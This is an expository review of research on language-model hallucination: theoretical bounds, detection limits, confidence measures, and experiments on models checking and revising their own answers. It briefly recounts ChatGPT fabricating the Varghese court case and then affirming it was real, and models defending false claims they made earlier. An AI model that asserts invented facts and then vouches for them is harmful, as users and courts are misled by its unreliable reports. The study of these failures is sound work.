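Consider one person whose birthday the training distribution always gives correctly. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.0055. The classifier's threshold is 1/364. These four hypothetical models divide their probability differently:

| Where the model puts its probability | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
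|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly on all 365 dates | 0.5 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| All on "I don't know" | 0.5 | 1 | −0.006 | 0 |
| 30% on the right date, the rest evenly on the wrong ones | 0 | 0.7 | −0.706 | 0.7 |
| 40% on the right date, 60% on one wrong date | 0.001 | 0 | −0.003 | 0.6 |

In the first row, every date has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. It therefore mislabels every valid string but no errors, so err_iiv is 0.5. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 99.5%, and the actual rate is 364/365. One missing piece of information causes both the false date and the useless verdict, so an experimenter who observed both failures would be wrong to count them as separate faults.

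The second model's classifier is just as bad, yet the model never states a falsehood. Poor discrimination forces errors only when δ is small, meaning that the model also has to resemble its training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable for all language models. They note that a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else.

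The third and fourth models show that the converse fails too. The third assigns the right date about 156 times the probability of any wrong one, and its classifier makes no mistakes. A program that draws its answer at random from these probabilities will still give a wrong date 70% of the time. This resembles a system that has a sound check but doesn't act on it. Always choosing the most probable date would eliminate these errors.

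That fix would make the fourth model worse. This model has learned one wrong date, perhaps a namesake's, and rates it as more probable than the right one. Its classifier rejects 363 of the 364 wrong dates, so it scores almost perfectly on a test that picks errors at random. But the wrong date it accepts is the one the model will give. Healthy people have a similar weakness when they notice most wrong names but accept Moses in place of Noah. A low err_iiv is therefore weak evidence that a model can catch its own mistakes, and the inequality sets no upper limit on err.

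This classifier is only a threshold on the base model's probabilities. The model is not asked whether the date is right, and no second system checks it. A biographical dictionary could classify the same strings perfectly without changing err_iiv. The result therefore establishes a shared cause for bad generation and bad discrimination within one distribution, but only experiments can show whether a separately prompted check would do better.

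### Facts that appear once in training

A version of the inequality that includes prompts covers many people at once. If a model has memorised 800 of 1,000 birthdays and guesses evenly on the rest, err_iiv is 0.1 and the error rate must be at least 19.5%. Predicting errors from training data requires estimating how much the model will not have seen.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) considered arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from any rule or pattern. Their example is a sentence about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A base model should treat such sentences as likely, because people write them, but nearly all those it could make up would be false.

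They used an estimator that I. J. Good published in 1953 and that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them were of species seen only once. The chance that the next sighting is a new species is then roughly 20%. In the same way, the share of training facts that appear exactly once estimates how often the underlying source would produce a fact that is missing from the training data. A calibrated model has to reserve about that much probability for unseen statements. It has no means of telling which of them are true, and false ones are far more numerous, so most of the reserved probability lands on falsehoods. With at least 99% probability over training sets, in the simplest case:

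hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of training documents. Kalai and colleagues later recovered a similar bound from the Is-It-Valid argument and extended it to prompts and "I don't know" responses. Their version subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from the once-seen share, where N is the number of training examples. If 20% of examples are birthdays that appear once and N is 100 million, the error rate must be at least about 18%, minus δ. With only 10,000 examples, the correction is 0.9, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative. They also describe a calibrated learning procedure whose error rate is close to the once-seen share, so the bound could not be much stronger under the same assumptions.

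This explanation largely doesn't cover invented citations, perhaps the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala note that even an uncited article usually appears several times, on its authors' web pages and in publication indexes. They see no statistical reason for a model to make up references, and suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. Court decisions probably also appear more than once, in which case the bound doesn't account for *Varghese*. The bound also applies to models that can recognize their own errors. Kalai and Vempala cite evidence that models can often identify their own hallucinations, and find it consistent with their result because even an ideal predictor would still produce them.

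Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control. They used 10,000 film facts to train simple models that predict each word from the one before it, and varied how many of the facts appeared only once. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly, from about 0% when no facts appeared only once to about 50% when all of them did. They then fine-tuned T5-Small, an older and much smaller model than today's chatbots, on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training made the model less calibrated and cut hallucinations by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same.

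That combination suggests that the model learned few new facts and instead became more likely to produce those it had memorised well. The method is also sensitive to timing. In two GPT-2 models, repeating examples helped only when done early in training, and late repetition increased hallucinations.

Giving up calibration does not always prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, worked in Kalai and Vempala's framework but dropped the calibration requirement and asked only whether a model gives any probability to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. If at most K statements are true and |U| statements are unseen, then on average at least a fraction 1 − K/|U| of the probability on unseen statements goes to false ones. If this bound doesn't apply to the second birthday model, that is because "I don't know" doesn't assert a new fact.

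Das and Srivastava's result depends on treating every unseen statement as equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for statements about what strangers ate for lunch, but wrong for arithmetic, since a model can correctly add two numbers it has never seen together. They acknowledge that feedback on whether outputs are true might reduce hallucination even in a model that generates new statements.

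### Limited memory and the quality of the check

All these bounds concern facts that the training data lacks or barely covers. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, instead study a model that is trained on every fact, with all other statements counted as false. The model only has to score statements between 0 and 1 for how likely they are to be facts, but it has limited memory for facts that follow no pattern.

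One might expect such a model to forget some facts, or to be unsure about all of them. Guo and Li proved that, under the usual logarithmic loss and with facts very rare among plausible statements, the best use of memory is different. The model should give every fact the same high score, give most non-facts zero, and give a fraction *q* of non-facts exactly the score it gives to facts. The memory this takes is

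log₂(1/*q*) bits per fact

With five bits per fact, *q* is 1/32, so about 11 of a person's 364 wrong birthdays would look as good as the right one. Each additional bit halves that number. Raising the acceptance threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that excludes those 11 dates also excludes the right one.

This comes close to the one-factor account of delusion, in which a person reasons soundly but accepts a false belief because the evidence is misleading. The check here is as good as its memory allows, but it still assigns full confidence to some errors. The experiments roughly fit the theory. Guo and Li trained a small network to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters, and the tail of its scores for non-facts overlapped with its scores for facts. When they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model, on real book numbers and invented IDs, it used 14 to 22% more information than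 the theoretical minimum for its error rates.

It is less clear how much a large commercial model is constrained by its memory. Such models have billions of parameters, and Guo and Li can only argue that random facts compete for this capacity with grammar, reasoning and everything else.

### Detecting hallucinations from true statements alone

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked what a detector that doesn't share the model's weights could learn from examples. In their game, an adversary picks K, the set of true statements, from a known list of possible sets, or "worlds", and G, the set of everything some language model can output. At each step the detector receives one true statement, and it eventually receives them all. It may ask finitely many questions of the form "can the model output this?", and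 then it guesses whether G contains any falsehood. It succeeds if, after some finite time, all its guesses are right.

"(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models" proves that a detector can always succeed on a given list of possible worlds exactly when the true world can be identified from the same examples. One direction is easy, because a detector that has identified the true world can search the model's possible outputs for one that is false in that world. For the other direction, the proof gives each possible world to the detector as though it were a language model. True examples rule out worlds that omit something true, and the detector rules out worlds that contain something false. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that the true world can be identified only for rather special lists, so detection is usually impossible too.

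A small example shows why detecting hallucinations is difficult. Number all statements 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose that either all of them are true or only the first *n* are, with *n* unknown. The model can output any of them. An adversary shows the detector statement 1 repeatedly until it guesses that the model hallucinates, which it must eventually do because statement 1 might be the only true one. The adversary then does the same with statement 2, then 3, and so on forever. Every statement turns out to be true, so the model never hallucinates, yet the detector has wrongly guessed infinitely often that it does.

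Karbasi and colleagues give a different example, in which the true statements are the multiples of some number, and state that no detector exists for it. This is wrong, because the smallest number shown to the detector will eventually be that number, which identifies the full set of true statements. The theorem doesn't depend on this claim.

The result reverses if the detector receives every statement with a label saying whether it is true, because it can then check whether the model is able to output anything labelled false. This works for any countable list of worlds. Karbasi and colleagues take it as support for training on human feedback, but the proof requires every falsehood to appear with a label eventually. They leave open how many labels a detector needs in practice and what happens if some are wrong.

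The impossibility result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It requires the detector to decide correctly, in every possible world, whether a model *ever* produces a falsehood. A check that caught 60% of wrong answers and rejected few right ones would fail that requirement but still be useful.

Generation is easier than detection in this framework. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that, for any countable list of possible worlds, each with infinitely many true statements, an algorithm that sees only true statements can eventually produce new ones without further mistakes, even where no detector could confirm that they are true. Kalai and colleagues describe generation as the harder task, but they require more of the generator. Their model must reproduce how often each statement occurs, including statements it hasn't seen, whereas Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm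 only has to find some true statement each time.

The algorithm can therefore limit itself to safe statements. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, note that the original algorithm might cover a vanishing share of the true statements, though a later one covers half, which is the most that any algorithm can guarantee. They also show that some errors can be unavoidable for larger, uncountable lists. For any error rate above zero, there is such a list on which an algorithm can achieve that rate but no lower.

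### What changes when the system can look things up

Access to outside information weakens most of these limits. Guo and Li's memory bound no longer applies to facts that the system can read from a document. Kalai and Vempala recommend consulting a database of facts during generation, even one built entirely from the training data. They add that there is no clear statistical reason for errors about a document the model has been given, because a program could compare the output with the document and discard what doesn't match.

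The Is-It-Valid inequality still holds for a system with search, but its values change. If the model with 200 unknown birthdays finds 150 of them online and gives those dates, its err_iiv falls from 0.1 to 0.025 and its minimum error rate from 19.5% to 4.5%. It still has to guess or abstain for the remaining 50 people, and Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring tests favours guessing.

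A separate detector can use a complete record in place of labelled errors, since any claim missing from the record must be false. Legal databases are fairly close to complete, so the absence of *Varghese* from them was good evidence that the case didn't exist. No such record exists of what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch, so failing to find the sandwich would be almost no evidence that she didn't eat it.

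Some errors don't come from missing information. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

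## Experiments that ask a model whether its own answer is true

The Is-It-Valid inequality leaves open whether a model would judge an answer better if someone asked it to. In the basic experiment, a model answers a question, and the researcher then shows it the question and answer in a new conversation and asks whether the answer is correct. The researcher starts a new conversation because the model may defend its earlier answer in the original one, as perhaps happened when the lawyer asked ChatGPT about *Varghese*.

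### Three measures of confidence

A plain yes or no doesn't show how close the decision was, so researchers usually record a degree of confidence. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave a model a question and a "proposed answer", followed by the options (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A), and it measures how the model judges that particular proposed answer.

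Stated confidence is a number that the model writes out, such as "80%". Anyone can get it from a chatbot, even if the developer hides the token probabilities. But the model generates this number the same way it generated 1847 as the composer's birth year. The number may reflect how people usually talk about certainty more than anything about this answer.

To measure agreement, the third measure, a researcher asks the model the same question several times, sampling its tokens at random, and counts how often the answers match. If the model answers 1847 in five of ten replies, 1851 in three and 1849 in two, agreement on 1847 is 50%. This describes how widely the model's candidate answers are spread. The model isn't asked to judge them, so any checking is done by the program that counts the answers.

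Simple counting runs into trouble with longer answers, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, grouped the sampled answers by meaning first. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, which a language model decides. If P(*c* | *x*) is the total probability of the answers to question *x* that share meaning *c*, then

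semantic entropy = −Σ P(*c* | *x*) log P(*c* | *x*)

A simpler version uses the share of samples in each group as that group's probability. For the composer, that gives −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. Ten matching answers would give zero, and ten different ones about 2.30.

Researchers often compare such measures using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A check that rejects every answer also rejects every error, but this doesn't raise its AUROC.

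### Early evidence that models can catch their own errors

Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, mathematical word problems, short programming tasks and guessing the last word of a passage. When the largest model gave one of its own answers a P(True) above 50%, that answer was far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. The difference grew with model size, which suggested to them that as models get larger, they improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

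The scores were better at separating right answers from wrong ones than at matching how often the answers were right. With no labelled examples from the task, the largest model gave nearly all its arithmetic answers a P(True) above 50%, including the wrong ones. Showing it 20 labelled examples improved calibration but had little effect on the AUROC. Showing it five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped more on the short-answer tasks. If those samples include "Thomas Jefferson" twice and also "James Monroe", for example, the model can compare Monroe with Jefferson.

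Two of the results suggest limits to self-evaluation. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary between what it would accept and reject, as one would expect if it generated them because they seemed plausible. The largest model also tended to avoid "none of the above" in multiple-choice questions, which matters because a check that can only rank candidates is of limited use when all of them are false.

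Farquhar and colleagues later compared P(True) with semantic entropy on six open-weight models and five sets of questions. Across the 30 combinations, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 and P(True) 0.698, even though the P(True) test included alternative answers and, where space allowed, up to 20 labelled examples. A program that compared ten answers therefore predicted errors better than the model's own verdict. On the two-factor account, the spread of candidates contained information about doubtful answers that the model's own judgement did not fully reflect.

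The method can wrongly flag an answer as doubtful. This happened when Farquhar and colleagues asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service. Some replies gave only the year and others the full date, so the program put them in separate groups. In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) also object that the groups can depend on the order in which the program compares the answers, and they propose letting an answer belong partly to several groups. Varied answers don't always indicate an error, either. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models often wrote several different programs that all worked.

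A more basic limit is that semantic entropy detects only errors that vary between replies. Farquhar and colleagues call these "confabulations", a narrower use of the word than the clinical one, and distinguish them from errors a model makes consistently because it learned something false. If every reply gives 1847, semantic entropy is zero whether or not the year is right.

### False claims that a model rejects in a fresh context

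Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, looked for false claims that a model makes only because of something it has already said. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, which asked whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. These questions usually take several steps to answer, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and explained afterwards.

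Many of the answers were wrong, and the explanations supported them with false facts. GPT-4 said that 10,733 was not prime because it was 3 × 3,577. When asked in a new session whether 10,733 was divisible by 3, it said no. Overall, ChatGPT rejected 67.37% of the false claims from its own explanations, and GPT-4 rejected 87.03%. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing because an early mistake leads to others that the model would not otherwise make. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) gives a similar explanation, in which the earlier text strengthens a learned association with the false continuation.

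Every claim in the second step was false, so those percentages come with no measure of how often a model would wrongly reject a true claim. A general habit of saying "No" probably doesn't explain the whole result, because GPT-4 wrongly said "Yes" to most of the original questions about senators and flights. The second question was also much easier than the first, because testing whether 3 divides a number takes one calculation, while showing that the number is prime takes many.

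GPT-4 got only 16.6% of the original questions right and ChatGPT 39.87%, both below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Within each set the correct answer was always the same, so these low scores partly reflect a bias towards the opposite answer. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the models answered every senator question correctly, and their error rates fell to 10% or less on prime numbers and 30% or less on flights. Most of the original errors therefore came from answering before working through the steps.

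The false factorisation itself is best described as an evaluation failure, in which the model ran no sound check in time. It could do the check, but did so only when a researcher asked a second question. Working step by step did not entirely remove the problem. In 94.9% of the cases where GPT-4 still reached a wrong answer, its reasoning contained a claim that it would reject when asked about it separately.

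### When judging is worse than producing

Other experiments found models that wrote answers well but judged them badly. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. The models and the people wrote an answer in one version of each task and picked the correct answer from a list in the other. On ten of the datasets, at least one of the models beat people at writing but lost to them at picking. GPT-4 also wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, but when asked about the story, it said that only one design was mentioned.

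These results contradict Kadavath and colleagues less directly than they seem to. *The Generative AI Paradox* compares models with people, so it shows that models judge less well than would be expected of people who write equally well, not that a model judges less well than it writes. The more relevant finding is that GPT-4's accuracy in choosing the right summary of a news article depended on the wrong options. It was 100% when the alternatives were about something else and 19% when they were wrong in subtle ways. Human accuracy stayed high in both cases.

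People with confabulation showed a milder version of this pattern in the Moses experiment, where they found closely related substitutes harder to reject. A model's own errors are probably more like the subtle alternatives than the ones that are easy to reject, because the model would rarely generate an obviously off-topic answer. Randomly chosen wrong answers would again make the test too easy.

A second line of work tests whether a model's judgments agree with the answers it generates. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" to "what is 7+8?" but "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, measured how often models contradict themselves in this way. In their trivia test, they asked a model to write one correct and one misleading answer to each question, then to pick the correct one. The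 model counted as consistent if it picked the answer it had offered as correct. The order of the options was random, so guessing would give 50% consistency.

GPT-4 was consistent 95.3% of the time on trivia, 75.6% on arithmetic and 62.0% on puzzles that required changing one number in an equation. Its average over five tasks was 75.8%. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a smaller model, Alpaca-30B, on the cases where its answering and judging roles agreed. Its consistency rose from 60% to 93%. Both its answers and its judgements became more accurate, although people supplied no correct answers for the training, so agreement between the roles was some evidence of truth.

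Still, consistency is the wrong target for a system meant to catch errors. ChatGPT was consistent when it made up the *Varghese* court case and then said the case was real. The hypothetical model with 1,000 questions accepted 750 of its own answers, so by the simplest definition it was 75% consistent. A perfect check would have accepted the 700 right answers and rejected the 300 wrong ones, for a consistency of 70%. A model that approved every answer would be 100% consistent without catching any errors.

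Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, use a stricter measure. They score many candidate answers, including unlikely ones, and correlate the model's tendency to produce each answer with its tendency to judge it correct. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the correlation was 0.76 for questions about categories and 0.58 for synonyms. The model correctly ranked "fruit" as the most likely continuation of a sentence about what kind of thing olives are, but wrongly answered no when asked whether olives are fruit.

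Their training method makes the check rank answers in the same order as the generator, and it raised the correlation between the two rankings by an average of 31.8 points. For categories, the correlation reached 0.94, but the check's AUROC fell from 0.970 to 0.935. On synonyms, the check improved slightly, but the generator almost stopped ranking correct words highly. The approach is also limited in principle, because a model can't use its judgement to correct its first inclination if the judgement always follows it.

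*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions to reasoning problems much more accurately after being trained to do so. They could also judge solutions from other models, and they needed fewer tokens to solve problems. This suggests that models check their own answers poorly at least partly because they haven't been trained to do it. It is less clear that training would help a model check a birth year, since it may have nothing to work the answer out from.

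### Errors made with high confidence

*Delusions of Large Language Models*, by Xu and colleagues, studies errors that confidence measures are likely to miss. It covers six sizes of Qwen2.5, two Llama models and Mistral-7B, all open-weight and instruction-tuned. The models answered trivia questions from TriviaQA and Google search questions from Natural Questions. Xu and colleagues called a wrong answer a delusion if the model's confidence in it was higher than its average confidence in its correct answers.

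The share of errors that crossed the threshold depended heavily on the confidence measure. The table gives the figures for TriviaQA. "Answer probability" is an average over the answer's tokens. The last two columns are for confidence stated with the answer and in a second round, respectively.

| Model | Answers that were wrong | Answer probability | Agreement | P(True) | Stated with answer | Stated afterwards |
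|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.8% | 25.5% | 20.1% | 35.3% | 62.0% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 48.6% | 77.8% | 76.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | 31.7% | 17.1% | 42.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.4% | 32.2% | 53.2% | 77.8% | 38.8% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.7% | 23.4% | 41.9% | 71.9% | 29.8% | 28.1% |

The two largest models made fewer errors than the smaller ones, but a larger share of their errors had a P(True) above the threshold. Combining measures lowered these shares. For Qwen2.5-72B, averaging P(True) with agreement reduced the share from 71.9% to 33.5%, which means that many errors that looked certain by one measure did not by the other.

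Xu and colleagues then tested whether high-confidence errors were harder to prevent than other errors. They gave the models six prompts that encouraged "I don't know" to different degrees. With the prompt that made Llama-3.1-8B refuse most often, the model declined to answer 40.3% of the TriviaQA questions where it had made a high-confidence error and 69.7% of those where it had made another kind of error. With the weakest prompt, the figures were 2.4% and 10.5%.

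Fine-tuning gave the same ordering. Xu and colleagues replaced wrong answers in the training data with "I don't know" and varied the share of the data that these replacements made up. At a share of one tenth, Llama-3.1-8B declined 21.7% of the questions with high-confidence errors and 43.9% of those with other errors. At one half, the figures rose to 72.7% and 91.3%, but the model declined 56.9% of all the questions, although it had originally got only 28.8% wrong. At least about half of its refusals were therefore on questions it had not originally got wrong.

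In a third test, the models saw their earlier answers and could either revise them or reply "I insist". They gave the second reply significantly more often for the high-confidence errors. *Delusions of Large Language Models* treats all three results as evidence that models hold these errors more firmly, as a patient holds a delusion.

Xu and colleagues also looked for a cause of high-confidence errors by fine-tuning a model on more than 30,000 questions about fictional entities, all with correct answers. For each high-confidence error that remained, an average of 27 other training examples had a similar question and the same answer the model had wrongly given. After the researchers removed such examples and trained the model again, its error rate fell from 6.8% to 3.8%, and the share of errors above the threshold fell from 9.9% to 3.8%. The model had apparently produced the false candidates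 by confusing similar facts.

### Whether the threshold makes such errors inevitable

If the threshold is the average confidence of a model's correct answers, some errors will nearly always be above it, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 500 questions with 90% confidence and 500 with 50%. It gets 450 of the first group right and 250 of the second. The average confidence of its 700 correct answers is (450 × 0.9 + 250 × 0.5) / 700, or about 76%. The 50 errors in the first group are above this threshold, so 17% of its 300 errors count as delusions.

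These confident errors do not require abnormal conviction, because answers given with 90% confidence should be wrong one time in ten. In Llama-3.1-8B, 20 to 25% of errors had more confidence than the average correct answer, with confidence measured by agreement and answer probability. That is not far above the share in this calibrated example, though the right comparison for a real model depends on how its confidence is distributed.

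A confidence measure that barely distinguishes right from wrong answers can put a much higher share of errors above the threshold. If a model writes "95%" beside nearly every answer and something lower beside a few, the average for correct answers will be just under 95%, and nearly all its errors will exceed that average. This may be why Mistral-7B's stated confidence put 92% of its errors above the threshold. Knowing the share of correct answers above the same threshold would help to test this explanation. If that share were also around 92%, the result for errors would reflect uninformative confidence statements rather than anything distinctive about the errors.

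The refusal results can be read in a similar way. Any model that declines when it is unsure, including a well-calibrated one, should decline more often on its low-confidence errors than on its high-confidence ones. To show that a model is less likely to decline because its answer is wrong, an experimenter would have to compare its refusal rate on high-confidence errors with its rate on correct answers given at the same confidence.

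Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, chose their threshold differently and also controlled for what the model knew. They kept only questions that a model reliably answered correctly, then asked them again after an introduction that might lead it to answer wrongly, such as a child's request for help with a school project. They set the threshold where it best separated equal-sized samples of right and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the new errors exceeded it. *HACK* (2025) found a similar range, from 9% to 43%, across several models, prompts and measures.

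This rule has the same problem, and in the calibrated example above it would again leave 17% of the errors above the threshold. But Simhi and colleagues have other evidence that these errors are not just a statistical effect. They compared the high-confidence errors that Mistral made on TriviaQA under two different introductions. About 28% of the combined set appeared under both, compared with 5% for randomly chosen errors. Because the model could answer the plain question, repeating it without the introduction would expose most of these mistakes, while a filter based only on confidence would miss them.

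### Errors that a model repeats

Errors that a model repeats when asked the same question again are harder to detect. Tan, Sun and colleagues (*Too Consistent to Detect*, 2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model had got wrong. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer, and inconsistent otherwise. They then tested how well several measures distinguished each kind of error from correct answers, using four open-weight models, a trivia question set and a science question set.

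| Measure | AUROC on inconsistent errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |

The collapse of semantic entropy on self-consistent errors follows almost directly from their definition. Tan and colleagues selected these errors because the sampled answers agreed, and semantic entropy treats agreement as a sign of truth. The result for P(True) is more informative, because a model can repeat an answer without judging it true when asked. P(True) did worse on the self-consistent errors in every comparison, but it usually remained better than chance. Probes, which are classifiers trained on the models' internal activity, also did worse on these errors.

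A model checking its own answers therefore tends to catch errors it would not repeat on another attempt, as well as false claims it made only to support an earlier mistake, but it tends to approve errors it would make again. For these repeatable errors, generation and evaluation seem to fail together, as they would if both relied on the same wrong memory. Tan and colleagues did not establish the cause, but suggest common misconceptions in the training text as one possibility.

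In Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of the total. All nine models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to current error rates. The trend matters more than the rates because it implies that a model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become harder for it to detect.

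Different models mostly repeat different errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. A second model is therefore a promising judge, although Llama may have gotten some of the other 90.4% wrong in some other way.

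## Experiments on self-critique and revision

In self-critique, a model checks what it has written for errors and then usually revises it. If it rejects its answer, it still has to generate a better one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, call this process intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside feedback, such as from a search engine, a calculator or a person.

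To revise successfully, a model has to notice that something is wrong, locate the error and replace it with something true. It also has to leave correct answers alone. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) argues for measuring detection, localisation and correction separately, since a model can be good at one and poor at another. For example, a model might suspect an error in its biography of a composer but change her birthplace, which was correct. Or it might correctly identify her birth year, 1847, as the error but replace it with 1849, when she was born in 1851.

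### How revision can lower accuracy

The hypothetical model that answered 1,000 questions rejected 180 of its 300 wrong answers and 70 of its 700 right ones. Suppose it replaces those 250 answers with new ones instead of withholding them, and a quarter of the replacements for wrong answers are right. It gains 45 right answers but loses 70, because any different answer to those 70 questions is wrong. Its score falls from 700 to 675, even though its check is much better than chance.

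More generally, let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *d* the share of wrong answers the model rejects, *f* the share of right answers it rejects, and *r* the chance that a replacement for a wrong answer is right. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *d* × *r* − *a* × *f*

With this check, revision raises accuracy only if *r* is above 70/180, or about 39%. This threshold rises as more of the model's first answers are right. If 95% of them were right, the same check would lower accuracy by 6.5 points even if every replacement for a wrong answer were correct.

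In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of competition mathematics problems. The model solved 52.6% of them on its first attempt. The researchers then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct the error, if any. Accuracy dropped to 41.4%, because the model corrected wrong answers to 4.6% of the problems but replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.8%.

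### The gaps between generating, discriminating and critiquing

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) measured this difference at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They fine-tuned models of several sizes to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. They also trained the same models to say whether a summary had a flaw and to write a critique describing one.

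To compare the three abilities on one scale, they measured how much each improved the summaries:

- The generation score, G, is the average quality of a single answer.
- For the discrimination score, D, the model writes two answers to the same question, and the researchers keep the one it rates as less likely to be flawed.
- For the critique score, C, the model criticises both answers. People judge how serious each criticism is, counting invalid ones as least serious, and the researchers keep the answer with the milder criticism.

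Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and its errors on two attempts are independent. At least one attempt will be right 91% of the time, so a perfect discriminator would score 21 points above the generator. If the model makes the same error both times, even a perfect discriminator gains nothing. The method therefore can't measure how well a model detects the errors it always repeats.

D and C were both higher than G, except on tasks the models couldn't do at all. For summaries, D was also higher than C, by about the same amount at every model size. Saunders and colleagues take this as a sign that even large models have relevant knowledge that they don't express as critiques. D was also higher than C on logic puzzles, but C was higher on addition and reading comprehension.

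The comparison is imperfect in both directions. People filter out invalid critiques, which helps C but not D. And a discriminator might do well on summaries by detecting a writing style that often goes with flaws, without identifying any particular flaw.

The larger models could also use their critiques to improve their summaries, while the small ones could not. But critiques seemed to work better than directly asking for a better summary only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. When summarizing, the model could compare its answer with the passage, but it has no such text to consult when it recalls a birth year.

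### Revision when nobody supplies the right answer

Several papers published in 2023 reported that models reasoned better after reviewing their own work. Huang and colleagues found that two of these papers had used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. The program kept the first answer if it was right and had the model try again only if it was wrong. The model therefore could not change a right answer to a wrong one, and *f* was zero by design.

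Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with and without this stopping rule. A model answered each question, then reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, for up to two rounds. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA of multiple-choice questions. HotpotQA consists of factual questions that require combining several facts, and the models had to answer these questions from memory. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

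| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the correct answer as stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

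The gains in the last column needn't reflect any ability to detect errors. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a program that guessed at random among the untried options would fix half of GPT-3.5's errors in two attempts, raising its accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. The actual figure, 89.7%, is only slightly higher.

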